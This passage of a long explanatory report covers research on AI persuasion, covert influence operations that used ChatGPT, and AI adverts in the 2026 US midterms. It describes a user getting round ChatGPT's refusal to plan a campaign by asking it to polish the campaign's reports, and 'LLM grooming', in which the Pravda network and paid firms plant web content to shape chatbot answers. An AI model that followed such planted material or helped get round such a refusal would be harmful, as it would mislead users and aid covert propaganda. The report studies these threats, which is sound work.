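Experiments that disguise the AI also test whether its persuasiveness depends on belief in hype, because people who think they are talking to a journalist can't be deferring to AI's reputation. If people were persuaded mainly because they thought of AI as an oracle, hiding it should have weakened the effect. Boissin and colleagues found no detectable difference when the AI was hidden, and Ballot and colleagues found a larger effect.

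A more direct test is to change what people believe about AI and then measure persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did this by lowering people's opinion of ChatGPT. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

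Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, the warning reduced the share who gave it up altogether from 34% to 22%. People who were warned stayed interested, writing more and arguing back more than those who were not.

So a belief that AI is neutral contributes to its influence, but nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after a warning that directly challenged that belief. The 28% reduction does not measure the contribution of hype, because believing that ChatGPT is not biased against your party is hardly an exaggerated view of AI. The warning may also have been too weak to show the belief's full effect, since between a fifth and a quarter of participants could not correctly recall what, if anything, they had read about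 bias.

The rest of the evidence is loose associations. Ballot and colleagues asked people who had knowingly debated an AI whether they agreed with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs". Those who agreed more had changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But they were asked after the debate, so they may have thought better of AI because it had convinced them, or worse of it because it had attacked their beliefs. Nieman Lab's coverage of the 2024 conspiracy experiments included the comment that the conversations worked "even for people who strongly distrust AI".

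There is little evidence on whether AI literacy, an understanding of how these systems work and fail, protects people from AI persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues found that experience with AI tools did not change how readers responded to the labels, but many people use a chatbot every day without learning how it makes mistakes, and responding to a label is different from responding to an argument. A more informative study would teach some participants about AI's errors before the conversation, then test whether they resist only its false claims or everything it says.

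### Mercier's case for vigilance

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks worries about mass persuasion start from a mistaken view of human nature. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* describes the thesis of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, that people are far more sceptical than they get credit for. He argues that if our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good. Since humans kept relying on what others told them, he infers that they must have evolved ways of filtering it. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

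In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) also cite evidence that people are not especially gullible. Even young children reject information from incompetent or malevolent people, and adults in surveys are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Altay told PsyPost that people are often "too stubborn" and trust reliable sources too little.

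On Mercier's view, vigilant people should change their minds when they hear a good argument, so it is consistent with his view that a well-informed chatbot persuades them. Vigilance also fits the finding that people argued more and were persuaded less after the partisan warnings gave them a reason to suspect the speaker. But vigilant listeners should also notice when a partner makes things up, and in the 2026 experiments they mostly did not. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were false with the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, which means the two measures shared only a quarter of one percent of their variation. Errors by the automated fact-checker would have weakened the correlation somewhat, but false claims were also as closely associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned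 a lot.

People did much better with headlines. In Altay and Gilardi's study, participants who saw headlines without labels rated true ones 1.3 points higher than false ones on a six-point scale. This may be because people seem to notice false claims that sound implausible but miss those that sound plausible. The false headlines came from fact-checking websites, which have reason to pick striking claims, whereas a chatbot's error may be a slightly wrong percentage in a sentence about rents, which contradicts nothing the listener remembers. People talking to the AI also had little time to look things up, since at full speed it made a factual claim roughly every 23 seconds.

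AI can also persuade people of larger claims when they have no firm view to start with. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with AI models. The models could talk people into such theories.

Knowing the subject may help people resist AI persuasion a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI's own effect could be larger or smaller than its lead, but unless the human persuaders drove the better-informed people away, the AI must have moved them by at least 5.4 points. The AI also had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological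 traits, so it is unlikely that a small gullible minority produced the whole average.

### When is it reasonable to accept a claim unchecked?

A listener who cannot check a claim does not have to ignore it. Suppose a resident thinks the library tax is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then hears five separate and plausible claims in its favour. Allowing for the chance of error, she judges that she would be 1.2 times as likely to hear each claim if the tax were a good idea as if it were a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply her odds by 1.2 for each claim:

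*new odds = 1 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5*

Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 71%. She hasn't checked anything, and one of the five claims may well be false, but she reasoned correctly from the information she had.

She is more likely to go wrong by forgetting that somebody selected the claims. A chatbot told to defend the tax will nearly always find points in its favour, whether or not the tax is a good idea. If she is only 1.05 times as likely to hear each claim when the tax is a good idea as when it is a bad one, five claims should raise her confidence in the tax from 50% to just 56%. Even if every claim is true, an advocate should change her view less than a neutral adviser would.

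People seem to make some allowance for an AI's aim or bias, though it is hard to tell whether they make enough. Voters in Lin and colleagues' election experiments shifted their views despite knowing the AI's aim. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants shifted theirs about a quarter less when they had reason to suspect bias. But the chatbot in that experiment was defending the consensus among academic economists, so discounting its arguments more would have left people further from expert opinion.

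Human persuaders benefit from the same habit of accepting plausible claims, and they were also more persuasive when they made more such claims. A voter who accepts a canvasser's figure for the cost of a new bus route is doing much the same thing as one who accepts the same figure from a chatbot. If this is credulity, most political persuasion depends on it, and the sceptic's objection is not specific to AI.

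AI greatly increases the number of unchecked claims a person can hear in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Why other people seem gullible

To find out why people worry so much about misinformation, Altay and Acerbi surveyed about 600 people in the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2022. They asked how serious a threat misinformation was, and how well participants, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. Of the participants, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves. If "people in general" means the typical person, no more than half of a representative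 sample could be right about that. Some of these participants may have been right, since the typical one had a bachelor's degree.

People saw misinformation as more dangerous the more vulnerable they thought others were to it compared with themselves, with correlations of 0.28 in the United Kingdom and 0.30 in the United States. None of the other four factors that Altay and Acerbi tested, which included dislike of new technology and a sense that the world is dangerous, predicted worry as strongly or as consistently. The link came mainly from thinking that strangers are vulnerable, and doubts about friends and family mattered little. Correlations of this size still leave most of the differences in worry unexplained. Despite the "because" in the article's title, a survey cannot show that thinking others gullible causes the worry.

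In a second pair of surveys, the more worried participants were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation. So fear of a gullible public could spread even if no one has measured how gullible the public is.

These surveys predate ChatGPT and did not cover AI persuasion, but the same thing could easily happen there. People who think the public is credulous will expect chatbots to sway it at will, and will probably exaggerate how much one conversation affects a stranger while exempting themselves. Sceptics who say that AI persuades only gullible people think just as poorly of those it persuades, and may be just as sure that they are not among them. They have little reason for that confidence, since in the experiments AI also persuaded people who knew they were talking to an AI and, very probably, people who knew the subject. Altay and Acerbi also warn that alarming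 stories about misinformation can make people distrust accurate news. Such stories might also make people distrust accurate answers from a chatbot.

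## How much do covert influence campaigns gain from AI, and what do people still do in them?

People were paid to take part in the conversations in the persuasion experiments, but an influence operation has to find its own audience, and AI seems to help least with that. In the operations that came to light in 2026, AI made posts cheaper to write and foreign authors harder to spot. People still chose the aims, and the operations that got furthest relied on accounts with large followings, editors who trusted a contributor, or employees who did not know whom they were working for.

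Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans ChatGPT accounts that it links to influence operations and publishes some of their users' prompts. The prompts are revealing because several operators asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports they had written for their superiors.

### The steps of an operation

An operation begins with an aim, such as turning Latin Americans against Ukraine. Its staff invent personas to hide behind, produce content and distribute it, hoping that real people will pick it up and repeat it. Afterwards somebody measures the results, if only to justify the budget. In the 2026 cases, AI and people divided the work roughly like this:

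| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Edits proposals and sketches plans, unless it refuses | Choose the target and the line to take |
| Personas | Writes biographies, draws logos and profile pictures | Invent the identities, open the accounts, hide their location, hire staff |
| Content | Drafts, translates and edits text, makes images, swaps faces in videos | Give instructions, supply drafts, act in videos, copy other people's articles |
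| Distribution | Writes code to automate logins, drafts emails to editors | Build up accounts, pay influencers, pitch to news outlets |
| Pick-up | Writes comments that imitate public interest | Decide, as readers, editors or politicians, whether to repeat the message |
| Measurement | Summarises activity and polishes reports | Supply the results, and sometimes exaggerate them |

In most of this work, people choose the message, which is the most directed kind of AI influence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to make cartoons about American tariffs that showed Donald Trump but not the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. An operator who orders comments in bulk may not consider every sentence, which comes closer to choosing only a goal. But none of these operators let a model run the campaign by itself.

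At least one campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's unit may have turned to another model, since the reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. They also mentioned 300 operators in a single province and thousands of fake accounts, so AI had evidently not removed the need for staff.

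All that work drew little attention. By the user's count, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. When OpenAI searched for the material about Takaichi, it found YouTube videos with no more than four views each.

### How far the posts travelled

OpenAI grades most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI.

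| Category | What an operation must do to reach it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post on one platform, with little sign that real people pick it up | Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | Post on several platforms, still with no pick-up | An Iranian network exposed in early 2025 |
| 3 | Reach some real audiences on several platforms | The Burke Institute (low end); Rybar, a Russian network (top end) |
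| 4 | Get into mainstream media | Articles by invented authors, from Iranian and Russian operations |
| 5 | Draw in prominent people, such as politicians | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | Provoke a change of policy or other concrete action, or call for violence | None that OpenAI has disrupted |

The scale measures how far a message spread, which can differ from how many people saw it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet OpenAI placed its ChatGPT-assisted work in Category 3. A smaller Russian operation, whose largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, reached the low end of Category 4 because African news sites published articles attributed to its invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin". Some of those articles may have had very few readers.

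A batch of tweets linked to Rybar is close to an experiment on distribution. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The texts were not identical, and somebody may have saved the best one for the largest account, but differences in wording could hardly explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views.

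A model could quickly write the 2,600 or so posts that, at 57 views each, would match the successful tweet, but those posts need accounts that last. The Chinese user complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. OpenAI also suspects that many of the posts with the lowest view counts never reached a real person. Two years earlier, Nimmo told reporters that AI had increased the volume of material and improved translation but had not solved the main problem of distribution (Michigan Public (2024)).

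Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two Chinese campaigns in its June report also had little or no engagement. One campaign, probably run by a private company with provincial governments as clients, used accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and accounts connected to it falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

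OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres and was itself a target. In its report, it calls the campaigns an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. But it also says that the operators exploited existing concerns, and that it found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond their own accounts. Opposition to data centres is therefore not evidence that the campaigns worked.

### Borrowing other people's credibility

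Some operators had more success by using or imitating institutions that readers or editors already trusted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Users who were very likely in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

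ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, including an article on migration that the site credited to a professor of food chemistry. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The promotional posts typically had few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not establish their connection to the users in Russia.

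OpenAI argues that the institute matters more for what its operators could build on it than for the audience it had. That is a guess about the future, but two cases in OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, make it more plausible.

The first is an Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and a publication's submission rules, approved its edits, and asked it to write an email to the editor.

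Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes how one article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a local American newspaper, through PeaceVoice, an organisation the paper had worked with for years. The publisher trusted that relationship, so he did not check who the author was. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors appeared in Middle East Monitor, a website based in London. Another placement did not require fooling an editor, because the persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without review.

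Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. AI probably mattered less for volume, since a hundred articles in about 15 months is fewer than two a week, which a single freelance journalist could manage.

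The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of political comments for social media, and OpenAI found little evidence that these attracted much engagement (Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*). The same people, using the same tool on the same subject, did better when an established outlet carried the message, but how much better is unclear because nobody has published readership figures for the articles. CNN found no major mainstream organisation among the publishers, although one of them, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers (Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*). OpenAI could not identify the sponsor, but thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire.

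The second case, a Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark", is the only one OpenAI has placed in Category 5. The operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired local people to interview experts and write reports. These employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they seem to have produced most of the centre's original material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports and less often to make fakes.

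According to those reports, the operators also impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. The story reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country. The operators relied on teachers, journalists and a politician, none of whom had to know about the operation.

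24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by NBC News, describes another success by the scale's standards. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording of a water company official saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied it. A denial is a sign that a rumour has spread, but it may also stop people from believing the rumour.

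The operators' own accounts of their success need particular caution. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranians' internal reports seem to have inflated their results with misleading calculations. OpenAI can learn a lot from prompts about how an operation works, but they are not reliable evidence of what it achieved unless someone can confirm the claims elsewhere.

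### How Storm-1516 reaches a large audience

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that stages fake videos and spreads them through influencers. Linvill says that its videos typically use real actors, with AI replacing their faces. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how two videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate spread in October 2026:

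1. An X account that was about a month old and had few followers posted the videos.
2. A network of 15 accounts, which Linvill identified as bots, shared the post immediately.
3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. All three had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories.
4. Other accounts then reposted it in replies to politicians and journalists.

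One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. X suspended the original account and one of the large accounts, but copies were still circulating a week later (IBTimes UK, *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates*, 2026).

The quality of the fakes does not explain this. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, called a similar video about another Senate candidate "fairly low-tech". The large accounts supplied a ready-made audience with reasons to listen, which better software would not. Linvill compares the method to advertising, in which a company pays an influencer who belongs to the audience and knows what it wants to hear. He says Russian operations increasingly pay for this service. One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships, but that doesn't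 prove anyone paid it to share this video.

The video's 857,000 views are also weaker evidence of its reach than they seem. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation that found Russian operators using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts before the midterms. Some of the views must have come from real people, since the large accounts had followers who could see the video, but no published figure separates those views from the bots' views.

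### Does AI make propaganda better, or only cheaper?

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared a single propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. This is better evidence of what AI adds than a list of exposed campaigns, which cannot show what the same operators would have achieved without it. The site, DC Weekly, had ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other publications.

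After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time, so the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the whole increase in output.

The gain in cost could still be important. Suppose an operation has a 1% chance of getting any given story into a real news outlet. With 10 stories, its chance of at least one success is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%:

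*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

*n* is the number of stories, and the formula assumes that each story's chance of success is independent of the others. This overstates the operator's chances, because an editor who catches one fake will be more suspicious of the next. Still, the formula shows why mass production can be worthwhile even when each post is unlikely to succeed. The Chinese unit's 0.3% success rate meant that as many as 150 posts drew a noticeable response, although some of that response may have come from the unit's own accounts.

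OpenAI also cannot see all the AI that operators use. It reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that they increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no prompts for OpenAI to read. Its reports therefore understate how much AI some operations use, and may miss other operations entirely.

The exposed operations may also be the careless ones. Linvill thinks the Russians in Latin America helped get themselves caught by using ChatGPT as a shortcut for their paperwork. A disciplined group that never described its work to an American chatbot would be harder to find, and might also be better at persuasion. But a group can be competent and still be exposed. Researchers had already linked Storm-1516 to false stories before the 2024 presidential election, and it was still finding large accounts to share its videos two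 years later.

None of these reports measured what people thought before and after they saw the material. A person may share a video to mock it, or read an article without reacting and change her mind. Low engagement is fairly good evidence of failure when a post has four views, since four people cannot shift a national debate. High engagement is much weaker evidence of success because it shows only that a message had a chance to persuade people, especially in an election where voters hear thousands of other messages.

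### Writing for chatbots instead of people

An operation that cannot attract readers directly might still reach people through a chatbot. Developers train chatbots on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before answering, so an operator can publish material in the hope that it will enter a chatbot's training data or be cited in its answers. Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming".

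The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few human visitors, so researchers suspected the articles were meant for software to read.

Whether this works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the claim. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

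The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article based on it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots referred to Pravda sites mostly in response to narrow questions on which more reliable sources had published little. In such a "data void", a chatbot may cite propaganda because its search found nothing better, and the size of the network matters less than the lack of competing sources.

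If so, planted material is unlikely to change a chatbot's answers about a major war, which thousands of reliable sources cover. A false story about a town's library tax would be more likely to work, because it might be the only page on the subject. But both tests are more than a year old, and developers have since changed their models and search tools. Neither test measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

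Some organisations now openly try to influence what chatbots say. Marketing firms sell "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will find and cite them. In September 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed in a US foreign-agent filing that its work for Israel would include creating websites and other content to influence how GPT models framed their answers.

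The filing names the sponsor, but a person who asks a chatbot about Israel will not see the filing. She may know she is talking to an AI system without knowing who wrote the material behind its answer. To find out, she would have to open the sources the chatbot cites, if it cites any, and check who paid for them.

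## Why have large effects in experiments not produced visible effects in elections?

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in midterm elections for Congress and for many state governors. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) calls the campaign the first in which AI-generated adverts appeared regularly on television and social media. Foreign operators and fake accounts were active too, but nobody has shown that any of this changed a result. This is partly because campaigns mostly used AI to make adverts, whereas the large effects in experiments came from conversations. Even conversations that greatly change individual voters' opinions will have little effect on the electorate as a whole if they reach few people and most of the change wears off.

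### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

The standard count of AI political adverts comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group looks for adverts with an AI disclaimer, follows press reports, and checks any pictures its coders find suspicious. Later totals appeared in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and, just after the vote, in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

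| Period | AI adverts found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 campaign | Not reported | About $50,000 |
| 2026, to May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 2026, to early September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 2026, to 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| 2026, to the last weekend | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

The researchers call these totals an undercount because it is often impossible to tell whether an advert used AI. But the dollar figures can also overstate AI's role, because they estimate what sponsors spent on each advert as a whole, and in some adverts AI only touched up the pictures.

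More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed won despite an advert that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, James Talarico won after the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released a video that showed him defacing a Bible.

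The evidence that the adverts "didn't sway voters" is mostly the opinion of strategists and a few voters. A Democratic strategist thought many of the adverts were too absurd to work. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking the ones he saw were clearly fake, but could not recall any details. These opinions do not rule out an effect. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warns that viewers may recognise that a video is artificial and still be influenced by its false claims (UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026)).

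AI adverts were also a small part of what voters saw. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts spending for Republican Senate candidates at $267 million in the two weeks to 11 October, more than everyone spent on known AI adverts in the whole campaign. Using AI to make an advert saves the sponsor money but doesn't give viewers a new reason to change their minds. The campaign ad maker Fred Davis says that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

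### Fake accounts with small audiences

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence the midterms, apparently with little effect. According to the network analysis firm Graphika, cited by CNA, three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, posted more than 150,000 times on X in early October, targeting American, Israeli and French elections at once.

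The bots that inflated view counts for Russian fakes left obvious traces. A video that accused Senator Amy Klobuchar of taking suspicious donations had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. Storm-1516, which relied on the audiences of large accounts, probably reached more real people.

Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on four platforms concerning six races in five states, and judged that roughly one in nine came from accounts that were fake or acting in concert. But it also found that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. If the suspect accounts' posts made up a ninth of posts on X, as they did across the four platforms, and drew the other 0.2% of views,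 they averaged about one-sixtieth as many views as other posts.

Cyabra has a commercial reason to find many fake accounts, and outsiders cannot easily check its classifications. In 2022 it estimated that 13.7% of Twitter profiles were inauthentic, while Twitter put false or spam accounts at under 5% of its daily users (The Straits Times' *Fake US election-related accounts proliferating on X, study says*). Twitter had the opposite incentive, and the two percentages measure different things. The finding about views is more believable because it makes Cyabra's product seem less necessary. Cyabra also said people ran some of the fake profiles, so the count does not measure AI activity.

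Other AI-made accounts did find an audience. The New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated pro-Trump influencers, and some of their posts had over half a million views, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Trump himself shared content from one such persona. TikTok thinks the people behind the accounts were spammers chasing engagement. Many of the viewers probably supported Trump already, so the posts may have won him very few new supporters.

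### Why a lost race proves little

Suppose a candidate runs an AI advert and loses with 47% of the vote. That result doesn't show whether the advert helped or hurt him, because without it he might have received 46% or 48%.

In 2026 there were also other reasons for Republicans to lose. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* notes that the president's party typically loses seats in midterms. Voters were also unhappy with Trump and the cost of living. During the Republican primary, an AI advert supporting Paxton showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary and lost in November, but neither result alone is good evidence of whether AI adverts helped him.

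Comparing races with and without AI adverts is not much better, because campaigns choose where to spend. They may put most money into close races, or turn to provocative adverts when they are already losing.

A better study would choose at random where the adverts run. Researchers could divide a state into several hundred small areas and show an AI-made advert in some, the same advert filmed with actors in others, and neither in the rest. Some weeks later they would survey residents without mentioning the advert and compare official vote counts across the areas. Including the filmed version would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the message. No published study of the 2026 adverts has done this.

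Researchers have run many such experiments on ordinary campaigning, and the results should lower expectations of AI. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, in which real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and reported "minimal persuasive effects" in general elections. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use this finding in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* to argue that laboratory results should be heavily discounted. Spending more does not seem to make campaigns much more persuasive. After campaigns had spent billions of dollars on advertising in 2022, the Wesleyan researchers concluded that "American politics mostly changed on the margins" (Wesleyan University's *Wesleyan Media Project Publishes New Study on 2022 Midterm Advertising* (2023)).

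So an AI advert with no detectable effect would perform about as well as most campaigning. The finding that campaigning has so little effect applies to general elections, where voters choosing between candidates already know which party they prefer. People can change their minds on other matters, and Kalla and Broockman have also found that long doorstep conversations can durably reduce prejudice.

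### From one conversation to a whole electorate

A simple formula connects the effect on one person with the effect on an electorate:

*average shift = share reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts − what opponents achieve*

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one conversation with a persuasive chatbot several months before the election. In the follow-up to the contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI's effect was 12.9 points at first, and about 14% of it remained 5 to 10 months later. If opponents do nothing, the average shift among all voters would be about 0.09 points on a 100-point scale (0.05 × 12.9 × 0.14).

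The answer depends heavily on how many people the campaign reaches and how often:

| Share of voters reached | Conversations each | Share that lasts | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1 | 14% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1 | 14% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 1, about a month before the vote | 40% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 10, adding up in full | 14% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 14% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10, each worth half the one before | 14% | 1.8 |
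| 50% | 10, adding up in full | 14% | 9.0 |

The 40% in the third row is roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. The rows with ten conversations are guesses, because nobody has measured the effect of repeated persuasion by a chatbot over a campaign. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers on partisan media have generally accepted that effects accumulate with repeated exposure. They probably do to some extent, but a chatbot has fewer new arguments to make in a tenth conversation about housing than in the first.

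Opponents can cancel most of this effect. If they reach 4% of voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, the net effect falls from 0.09 points to about 0.02. Both campaigns would have changed many people's minds, but the election result would barely show it.

Even without opponents, 0.09 points would be almost impossible to see. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a simple experiment needs in order to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

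*people in each group ≈ 16 × (spread of ratings ÷ difference)²*

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary. If it is 30 points, an experiment needs about 90 people in each group to detect a difference of 12.9 points, and about 1.8 million in each group to detect a difference of 0.09 points. Asking people for their views beforehand reduces both numbers, but detecting the smaller difference would still take far more people than an ordinary opinion poll includes. So a large effect in the laboratory is consistent with no visible effect in an election.

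A change in attitude also may not change a vote. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 20 to 33 points still opposes it, and someone who moves from 45 to 58 now supports it but may vote on something else. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Even on the generous assumption that each point of attitude change shifts the vote by one percentage point, a change of 0.09 points would amount to 900 votes in every million, enough to decide only an extremely close race.

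### Where the effect gets lost

The first reason is that campaigns have limited access to voters. A campaign cannot open a conversation with every voter, because messaging services and social platforms verify accounts and remove suspicious ones. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to tighten as AI improves.

The next reason is lack of attention, which Chen and colleagues measured. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts, 73 (0.9%, as shown in the first row of the table) wrote at least two messages. Writing two messages can take only a minute, far less than the conversations in the persuasion experiments took.

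Differences in exposure can easily outweigh differences in persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises researchers for concentrating on how much a message persuades the people who see it, when its total impact also depends on how many people see it. A chatbot that is twice as persuasive as its rival has less influence if it reaches a third as many voters. Exposure also varies much more than persuasiveness across digital content.

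Party loyalty limits the effect even on people who listen. A lifelong Democrat may accept a chatbot's case for one Republican policy and still vote Democratic because of a dozen other policies. The largest effects came from experiments on single policies, many of which people had probably never thought about in detail, whereas voters have had months to settle on a candidate by polling day.

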